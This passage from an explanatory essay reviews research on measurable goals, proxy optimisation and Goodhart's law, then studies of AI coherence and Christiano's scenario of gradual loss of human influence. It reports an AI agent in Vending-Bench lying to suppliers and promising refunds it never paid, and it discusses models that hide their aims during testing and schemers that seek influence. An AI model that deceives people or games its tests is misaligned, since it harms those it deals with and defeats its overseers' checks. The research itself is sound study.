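If measurable goals help because they provide quick feedback, they should work better when people can see how they are doing, but the evidence conflicts. Two older reviews found that adding feedback to a goal improved performance by 0.56 and 0.63 standard deviations. In the newer meta-analysis, goals worked no better in trials where everyone received feedback. Giving people both a goal and feedback had almost no effect in 25 comparisons with people who got neither, although these comparisons were small and their results varied widely. Group goals worked better than individual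 goals. This may be because a shared score helps people coordinate, but group members may also have worked harder because others were counting on them.

A goal that is harder to measure can be more useful. Sports psychologists distinguish process goals, such as keeping one's elbow in, from performance goals, such as running a personal best, and outcome goals, such as winning. *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* reports effects of 1.36 for process goals, 0.44 for performance goals and 0.09 for outcome goals. Anyone can check who won a race, but the result depends on the other runners, and an athlete can't learn from it what to change.

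Specific goals may also lose their advantage when nobody knows in advance what a good result would look like. *SMART goals are no more effective for creative performance than do-your-best goals* (2024) found no creative benefit from the specific, measurable goals that many managers recommend. People also seem to enjoy exercise more with an open goal, such as seeing how far they can walk in six minutes. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity* describes studies in which open goals led to less pressure and better moods than specific ones, and suggests that this might help people keep exercising.

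### Targets and monitoring in organisations

Many public agencies have goals that are hard to state, let alone measure. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, used agencies' own planning documents to measure how vague their goals were. For example, they counted an agency's goals as more ambiguous if few of its performance indicators were objective measures of results, or if it had many targets with no clear priorities among them. In a survey, employees of agencies with more ambiguous goals generally rated their agency's productivity and quality of work lower.

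This doesn't show that clearer goals would improve an agency. Diplomacy is harder to measure than posting pension cheques, and it may be harder to do well. Employees may also rate their agency's work more highly when they can see it meeting a target. Researchers have had trouble getting better evidence because government programmes rarely share a common measure of performance, as Jung points out in *Extending the theory of goal ambiguity to programs*.

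Private firms are easier to compare. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen studied 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, including how the firm tracked its output, set targets and rewarded staff. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms were doing. Higher-scoring firms were more productive and profitable, grew faster and were less likely to go bankrupt. But this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on good management.

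Bloom and other colleagues dealt with that problem by running a field experiment in textile firms near Mumbai, reported in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013). Consultants spent a month assessing 20 plants and recommending changes. In 14 of them, chosen at random, they then spent four more months helping managers make the changes. These plants began to record every defect in the cloth, analyse the records and discuss them at daily meetings. They also tracked their stock more closely and maintained their machines before they broke down. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants, and within three years the firms that had received the extra help had opened more plants.

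This is the strongest evidence that measurement improves a whole organisation, but the consultants also made many other changes, such as tidying the factory floors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from measurement. Much of the gain came from fewer defects and smaller stocks, which suggests that feedback mattered more than settling disputes. The gains only partly lasted. About eight years later, the researchers found that the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices but were still better managed than the control plants.

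### One objective or several

A firm can measure all its goals and still have no way to choose between them when they conflict. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argued that a firm with several objectives to maximise in effect has none. Suppose a bakery's directors tell its manager to maximise both profit and market share, and a price cut would raise market share by five percentage points but reduce profit by £50,000. The manager can justify either cutting the price or keeping it, and the directors can't call either choice a failure.

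Jensen criticised stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees, customers and neighbours. He thought managers liked it partly because it left them accountable to nobody. He wanted firms to maximise their total long-run market value, and to treat employees and customers well because no firm can create such value while mistreating them.

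The logical part of Jensen's argument is sound but proves less than he wanted. To choose consistently between profit and market share, the manager needs some rate of exchange, just as the hospital needed one between transplants and infection control. Any rate would make the choices consistent, so the argument gives no reason to prefer market value to a weighted sum that includes employees' welfare. The directors could also ask for the highest profit possible without redundancies, which gives the manager a clear instruction and still protects jobs.

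R. Edward Freeman, the philosopher most closely associated with stakeholder theory, and its other defenders also reject Jensen's picture of a manager who always chooses between fixed alternatives. They think much of a manager's job is to find options that make several groups better off, and that a manager who assumes every gain for employees is a loss for shareholders will stop looking for them. Looking for such options doesn't remove the conflict over the price cut, but it may reduce the number of such conflicts.

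Jensen's practical argument is about accountability, which requires an objective that is measurable as well as single. Long-run market value is no easier to check in time than long-run survival. The share price is a proxy for it, but Jensen later warned, in a 2005 paper on overvalued shares, that this proxy can fail badly. He argued that when investors expect results a firm can't honestly deliver, its managers come under pressure to take reckless risks or commit fraud to justify the price. Having a single objective gave such firms a consistent direction and made the damage worse.

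### What people neglect to meet a target

*Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez and three other management researchers, collects cases in which targets did harm. In the early 1990s, the American retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour. Staff met it by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. The company rushed the car, the Pinto, into production to meet a deadline, with a fuel tank that could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

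The paper also cites an experiment in which students had to improve a paragraph with mistakes in both grammar and content. Those given the goal of correcting the grammar were less likely to fix the content than those asked only to do their best. In another experiment, people solved word puzzles and reported their own scores. Those with a specific goal overstated their scores more often than those without one, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal.

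Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, dosing them carefully and watching for side effects. Locke and Latham replied the same year that this conclusion relied too heavily on anecdotes, and that hundreds of studies had found benefits. The cases can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many firms set an hourly sales target without any fraud. But even hundreds of studies that measured only corrected grammar would make the grammar goal look like a success, without revealing what it displaced.

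### Rewards for part of a job

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of displacement in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a teacher whose employer can measure pupils' test results but can hardly measure their curiosity. If the teacher has limited time and energy and is rewarded for test results, spending an hour on curiosity means giving up the reward that hour could have earned.

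A small version of the model shows how this works. Suppose a teacher spends t hours a week preparing pupils for tests and q hours encouraging their curiosity, and receives a reward b for each hour of test preparation. The teacher chooses t and q to maximise

6(t + q) + bt − ½(t² + q²) − ½tq.

The first term is the satisfaction of teaching, the second is the reward, and the rest is tiredness. The last term makes an hour of one activity more tiring the more time the teacher has spent on the other. Suppose also that pupils need both, so that the value of the teaching is t × q. The teacher will respond to different rewards as follows:

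| Reward (b) | Hours on tests | Hours on curiosity | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward helps because the teacher works longer and still spends some time on curiosity. A large reward does harm, even though the teacher works 50% longer than with no reward and the test results keep improving. An administrator who saw only the test results would keep raising the reward.

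Holmström and Milgrom also considered a teacher who doesn't mind how they divide their hours between test preparation and encouraging curiosity. Even a tiny reward for test scores then moves all the teacher's time to test preparation, so if curiosity is essential, a fixed salary is better than any such reward. They used this to explain why so many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure part of the work. They suggested dividing jobs so that some people do the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards for performance, while others do the rest.

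The result holds only if the two activities compete. If pupils who prepare well for tests become easier to interest in other things, the last term in the formula changes sign, and a reward for test preparation increases the time spent on both. Whether a measured target displaces the unmeasured part of a job therefore depends on the job.

### When the measure leaves something out

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* opens with a case from 1902, when French officials in Hanoi feared an outbreak of plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. People delivered more and more rats, and some turned out to be breeding them.

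Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete measure must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A machine optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

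Their main example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no level can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. It could then go through these stages:

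| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so a check halfway through would show both improving. The campaigner did not account for the possibility that the true value could later fall.

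Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If some well-being were left, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so the process would not have settled.

That may still be better than the starting point. Their second theorem guarantees harm only if two further conditions hold. The first is compactness, which here means roughly that, for any minimum standard, changing an attribute far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or worse than that standard. This tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or takes more resources to increase, as there is more of it. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

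The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak a condition, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and often they can't. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the possible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. A machine that maximises only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, even though all the beauty is gone.

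Compactness is also too strong an assumption, because it never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Putting such a limit on the value of happiness and beauty doesn't change which states are better than others, and the machine still sacrifices all the beauty. So the proxy can fail in the same way even though the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two simpler conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds when the best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one omitted attribute. Optimising the proxy will then miss the best state. "Actual Balance" holds when the world already has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, and every possible state with the minimum of it is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance holds in the example that starts with 3 of each and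 fails in the one that starts with 2.

These conditions are easier to apply to real organisations. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If a department whose papers had no significance would be worse than the present one, however many it published, then maximising publications will eventually do harm. Neither the original theorems nor Neth's argument shows how soon, so a firm might change owners and products several times before the harm arrives.

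A measure can include everything people value and still mislead if its weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a restaurant system that optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely. They prove that for any efficient combination of the two, meaning one where neither can improve without reducing the other, optimising some proxy that values both will produce that combination.

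As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that such proxies exist. The damage they do depends on the available trade-offs. Suppose the owner values satisfaction (a) and meals served (b) at 2a + b, but the system maximises a + 2b. If the possible combinations satisfy a² + b² ≤ 100, the owner still gets 80% of the best possible value. If they satisfy a + b ≤ 10, the system maximises meals and produces no satisfaction, so the owner gets only 50%.

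Pursuing a goal consistently doesn't prevent any of these problems, and keeping the goal fixed makes them worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by changing the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. Neth replies that this requires measuring all the attributes, and that people who could do so would hardly need a proxy. Even so, an organisation that drops a target when it sees results getting worse will avoid some of the damage, if the harm shows up in time.

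### When progress towards a goal looks like failure

A measure can omit nothing that matters and still lead a search astray. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved programs to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, they bred each new generation from the programs that left the robot closest to the exit. In the other, which they called novelty search, they bred from the programs that left the robot in places unlike those reached before, regardless of their distance from the exit.

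In the harder of two mazes, the search for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, and novelty search succeeded in 39. Some dead ends came close to the exit but were separated from it by a wall. A robot on the correct route first had to move away from the exit, so its score fell and its descendants died out. Novelty search soon ran out of new places in the dead ends and had to explore the rest of the maze.

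Lehman and Stanley suggest that ambitious goals are often like this, because the steps that lead to them don't resemble them. This supports Ngo's point that innovation is hard to pursue with a metric. However, novelty search also has a measurable objective, which a computer can calculate at once. It is the average distance between a robot's final position and the nearest positions that others have reached. So the experiment compares two measures, and the one that kept changing during the search did better. A score based on the remaining length of the correct route would probably have worked too, but calculating it would have required already knowing the route.

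Novelty search did well partly because the maze was closed, which limited the ways to fail. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could reach endless new places by wandering away, and novelty search rarely found the exit. Most real problems allow more behaviours that are new but useless than a walled maze does.

### The measured quantity and its purpose

Most of this research measures success by the target itself, and on that measure there is strong evidence that clear, measured goals improve performance. The effect is moderate, but it appears in hundreds of randomised comparisons and across many kinds of task.

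Much less is known about how well targets serve the purposes behind them. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change* offers one of the few direct comparisons. The effect of setting a goal was 0.37 standard deviations when trials measured what the goal specified, and 0.18 when they measured something related, such as weight loss after a goal of resisting certain foods. In the five comparisons where the measure was only marginally related to the goal, the effect was 0.10, and the true effect could have been zero. Some of this decline would occur even without any gaming or neglect, because weight depends on much more than the foods in question. The figures also come from different trials, and other differences between them may contribute. They still suggest that people who judge a target by its own numbers will overestimate how much it helps.

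Experiments on teachers' pay have compared the two yardsticks more closely, with conflicting results. In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer report on a randomised programme in Kenya that rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam results. Teachers held more preparation sessions but didn't attend school more often or set more homework. Their pupils did better in the exams that counted towards the rewards, but not in others. In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), however, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found that a similar programme in India raised results by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language after two years. Pupils there also did better in science and social studies, which didn't count towards their teachers' rewards. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the tested and untested parts of the job seem to have competed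 in Kenya and supported each other in India.

Firms that measure their work also tend to gain resources, the outcome most relevant to Christiano's claim. The Indian mills that tracked their defects became more productive and expanded. Their customers wanted cloth without flaws, so reducing the measured defects also improved what the mills could sell. At Sears, by contrast, customers couldn't tell whether their cars needed a repair, so for a while staff could meet their target at the customers' expense.

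## Whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable

Many arguments about the risks of AI assume that AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable, so that a very capable AI would pursue its goal more consistently than any person or company does. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed instead that agents tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are, an idea he calls the "hot mess theory". He points out that people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans.

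He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing what he expected to find. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

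The second panel's members often disagreed with one another, perhaps because their instructions combined several questions, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone with twenty unrelated interests would score low on the first question but might never undermine their own efforts. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may underrate the coherence of clever animals because they can't follow what the animals are doing, so a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone even if people rate it lower.

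Even if the theory is right, less coherent agents may achieve more than coherent ones, as the company of 10,000 achieved more than the better-coordinated start-up. Sohl-Dickstein describes an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently, so effectiveness can rise while the share falls if total ability grows enough.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

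Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the rankings with measurements. They gave AI models the same task at least 30 times and divided the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance reflects how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

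error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

where both parts are summed over all the tasks. At 0, a model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

For programming tasks, the researchers scored each automated test as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose three models each attempt a task that has two tests:

| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
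|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always | Never | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | Half the time | Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

A and B fail equally often, but only A's failures are predictable. C fails much less often than either, but has the highest error-incoherence of the three.

The real tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. On the multiple-choice questions, the leading models could give a probability for each answer, so that they could express doubt without switching between answers.

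In every kind of task, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. However, a long argument may be able to reach more of the wrong answers to a question than a short one can, so the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

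Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every kind. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. But on the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as models grew, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, although this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become less consistent on the hardest questions.

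In a more artificial experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. The variance here came from different starting points, since each network always chose its most likely next step.

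Averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. When o4-mini's answers to science questions were averaged in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 75% to 23%. An agent acting in the world can seldom do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

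These tasks all had well-chosen targets. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a model on the wrong target, consistent error could come to dominate as the model improves. A model that learned such a target perfectly would have no variance, so all of its error would be bias. Reward-seeking could produce this kind of bias wherever graders reward the wrong thing.

### The argument over the word "incoherent"

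The first version of Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper called its measure simply "incoherence", which many readers took to mean a lack of stable goals. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as almost completely incoherent, even though it is rarely wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent.

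Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program but still found the first model reassuring. He argued that if it ever pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would probably differ between copies and from day to day. RobertM worried about a model that hides its aims and behaves well whenever people test it. Its few test errors might be random even if its plan for later was perfectly consistent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as biased, because it would reliably bring about something nobody intended. But researchers would see that bias only if they tested the model where it acted on its plan.

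RobertM thought that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons, his 2023 survey of people's impressions and the experiment with the mathematical bowl. RobertM objected that small networks miss the bottom of the bowl because they are too weak to reach it, so their bias has little to do with pursuing a wrong goal. The third comparison, which used language models, gave mixed results.

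Other commenters questioned whether consistency is always desirable. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and someone who asks a model for ten story ideas doesn't want the same one ten times. Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with a definite target, but this limits what else their method can measure. Harder tasks don't necessarily make a model's mistakes more random, although another commenter called it obvious that they do. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its error-incoherence on that test is also p, so error-incoherence falls as the test gets harder and the model fails more regularly.

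A co-author agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The author added that they hadn't studied how few errors models make, or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy. The revised versions use "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

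Sohl-Dickstein still expects the errors of advanced AI to be mostly inconsistent, because better models will take on longer tasks. This follows if people keep giving models work near the limit of their abilities. But inconsistent errors would do little to protect anyone in the way of a much more capable system.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

A model can make random mistakes in chemistry and still have consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers repeated each question and reversed the order of the options because a model's answers can vary.

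They then looked for the utilities that best explained the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome x has an average μ(x) and varies randomly around it with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If x is better by one unit on average and both variances are 1, an AI should choose x about 76% of the time.

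Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, the chance that three sampled preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, was below 1%. The value these models placed on a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

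Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. The larger the model, the better its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve and the worse they fitted discounting at a constant rate. Hyperbolic discounting led Strotz's planner to abandon a plan to wait for £120. The larger models' preferences were therefore more coherent at any one moment, but they also more closely followed a pattern that can make an agent reverse its own plans.

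Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that a good fit to one list of outcomes reveals much, and tested whether preferences hold up when the outcomes change slightly. If a model prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new national park, for example, it should also prefer a drug that cures the disease. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven outcomes, each better than the last, and compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better step less often than a worse one:

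| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

When comparing two steps of the same ladder directly, most models chose the better one more than 95% of the time. Their choices became inconsistent only when the comparisons included an unrelated outcome. Coherence didn't simply rise with size, since the largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the middle one. Reasoning improved the coherence of all three GPT-5.4 models, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

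A model fails the test if there is a single small dip among the seven steps, even if the overall trend is clearly upward, as it usually was. But a model passes if it always chooses the drug over the park, no matter how little the drug does. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed unusually little from step to step.

A model may also contradict itself because it draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. If it used Alice's, Bob's and Carol's rankings a third of the time each, it would choose project X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each two thirds of the time, like the company board that voted in a circle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open models, using jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms.

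They looked for a subtler inconsistency than circular preferences. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, a single ranking with equally noisy scores implies that it will choose A over C at least 90% of the time. The models often broke this rule by more than chance could explain, and a mixture of rankings often predicted their choices better than one ranking did. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows some violations of the rule because it lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, so this result doesn't refute their work.

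A model's choices can fit a mixture of several rankings without the model having several sets of values. When comparing American cities by population, a question with one right answer, OLMo 3 7B made choices that fitted a mixture of nearly five rankings, probably because it had not reliably learned the populations. Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted a single ranking of the cities, but about three rankings of jokes, where there is no right answer.

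Even if a model ranks outcomes consistently, the ranking may have little influence on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, and the utilities predicted 94% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then asked the models to produce essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. AI judges that didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

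The models could do better work when told that the competition was important and that they must perform well. That instruction produced the preferred version 77% of the time. Attaching the prize to a plainly harmful cause made the work worse. If the models had simply disbelieved the sponsor's offer, the harmful causes should have made no difference either. Choosing an outcome when asked and working harder to bring it about seem to be separate tendencies.

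### Pursuing a goal and keeping to it

Any measure of goal-directedness has to deal with Shah's objection that every possible policy maximises some utility function. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, a project that Richard Ngo mentored, addresses this by comparing two probabilities. It defines a policy's coherence as the probability of getting it by choosing a reward function at random and then finding a policy that maximises that function, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing actions at random.

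The project estimated this ratio by training a program to estimate how likely each policy was to have come from a reward function rather than from chance. If the two origins are equally common and the program gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from a reward function, its coherence is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A twitching robot would score low, because few reward functions favour its exact sequence of twitches. In small simulated worlds, the clearest sign of a random policy was that it got stuck repeating an action that led nowhere. Nobody can yet calculate the ratio for a language model in a realistic setting.

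Tom Everitt, who led the 2016 work on self-modification, and other researchers took a more practical approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), measuring how much of its ability a model uses for a given goal. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to build a tower 90 centimetres high, and random stacking gives 50. If it builds a tower of only 70 when asked for the tallest one possible, it has used half of its relevant ability. Most of the models they tested didn't use all of their relevant ability, and encouragement helped only moderately. A model's goal-directedness was fairly similar across tasks and was distinct from its performance.

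A model can also start with the right goal and drift away from it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and three colleagues gave AI agents a goal and then exposed them to competing aims during long tasks. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but all the models drifted to some extent. As the record of past actions grew, they became more likely to continue its patterns, regardless of their instructions.

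*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests whether an AI agent can stay coherent while running a simulated vending machine for months. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones to avoid losing money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it.

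Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that a delivery had arrived early, couldn't find the goods and decided to close the business. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Agents rarely recovered from such episodes, and the episodes didn't coincide with their memory filling up. The agents could check their bank balance at any time, so having an easily measured goal wasn't enough to keep them pursuing it.

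Later models did much better. In a second version of the simulation, which lasts a year and also starts with $500, Claude Opus 4.5 finished with an average of about $5,000, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with about $8,000.

### Cause or accompaniment

These studies use "coherence" in so many senses that most of their results are compatible:

| What "coherent" means | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
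| Seems to pursue consistent goals | Sohl-Dickstein | Lower in entities that people consider more intelligent |
| Makes the same errors each time | Hägele and colleagues | Falls with longer reasoning; mixed results for size |
| Choices fit one set of utilities | Mazeika and colleagues | Rises with size |
| Choices hold up when outcomes improve | Ajayi and colleagues | No steady rise with size; reasoning usually helps |
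| Repeated choices follow one noisy ranking | Chawla and colleagues | Often fails; several rankings may fit better |
| Works harder for preferred outcomes | Zhou and Ackerman | No effect in seven models |
| Uses its full ability for a given goal | Everitt and others (2025) | Most models fall short |
| Keeps its goal under pressure | Arike and others | All drift, the best one very little |
| Runs a business without losing the thread | *Vending-Bench* | Early models sometimes collapse; later ones earn far more |

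Even where coherence and ability rise together, coherence may not be the cause. Larger models differ from smaller ones in knowledge as well as consistency, and knowledge can produce consistency. A model that has learned the populations of American cities will rank them by size the same way every time, so its consistency results from its ability. Similarly, turning on reasoning usually makes a model both better at many tasks and more consistent in its choices.

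Averaging is more informative because it makes a model more consistent without changing what it knows. In the earlier example, averaging ten attempts reduced the total error from 0.40 to 0.13 entirely by increasing consistency. But consistency magnifies whatever tendency a model already has. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts will be right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the model is correct 40% of the time.

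There is much less reason to think that orderly preferences improve performance. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment had very orderly preferences, but offering them what they preferred did not improve their work. Such preferences may matter more when an agent chooses its own projects, but a writing competition can't show that.

*Vending-Bench* comes closest to testing Christiano's claim, because it has a measurable goal and lasts long enough for stability to matter. Among runs by the same model, those in which it lost track of the task earned far less than the others. Since the model's ability was the same in every run, the collapses probably caused much of the loss, although bad luck with a delivery could have contributed to both the collapses and the low earnings. It is harder to say why newer models earn more, because they lose track of the task less often but also bargain better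 and sometimes cheat. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers to get lower prices.

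## What the claim implies for who shapes the long-run future

An AI that lies to suppliers to get cheaper stock for a simulated vending machine harms nobody. Christiano's concern is what happens when systems that are good at pursuing measurable goals run companies, police forces and government departments. In *What failure looks like*, he argues that people could lose their influence over the future in this way without any sudden takeover by a malicious AI. Together with a step that he spelled out in his exchange with Ngo, the argument is:

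1. Goals that people can measure quickly are already easier to pursue than goals they can't.
2. Machine learning widens this gap.
3. Those who pursue measurable goals are more successful, and so come to control a growing share of resources.
4. What people want for the future therefore has less and less effect on what happens, even while people grow richer.

The conclusion is about shares of influence, so it is compatible with great prosperity. Suppose companies pursuing a measurable goal start with 1% of the world's wealth and grow by 10% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 5%. After 99 years the companies own half of the world's wealth, but everyone else is about 125 times as rich as at the start.

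Christiano expects the measures to serve people fairly well at first and then to diverge from what people want. In his scenario, companies eventually make most of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who try to improve the world with their wealth end up with advisers who only convince them that they have succeeded. For a while, people can fix such problems by improving the measures. But as the economy becomes too complicated to understand, they have to find the fixes by trial and error too, choosing whatever scores best on some other measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because the appearance of prosperity is also easy to measure.

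### Patterns that seek influence

Christiano also describes a more sudden kind of failure. Some patterns, such as corrupt bureaucracies and growth-obsessed companies, act to expand their own influence and tend to spread unless suppressed. He thinks AI training may produce such patterns, because a system that wants influence, like the schemer described earlier, will score as highly as one that wants what its developers want.

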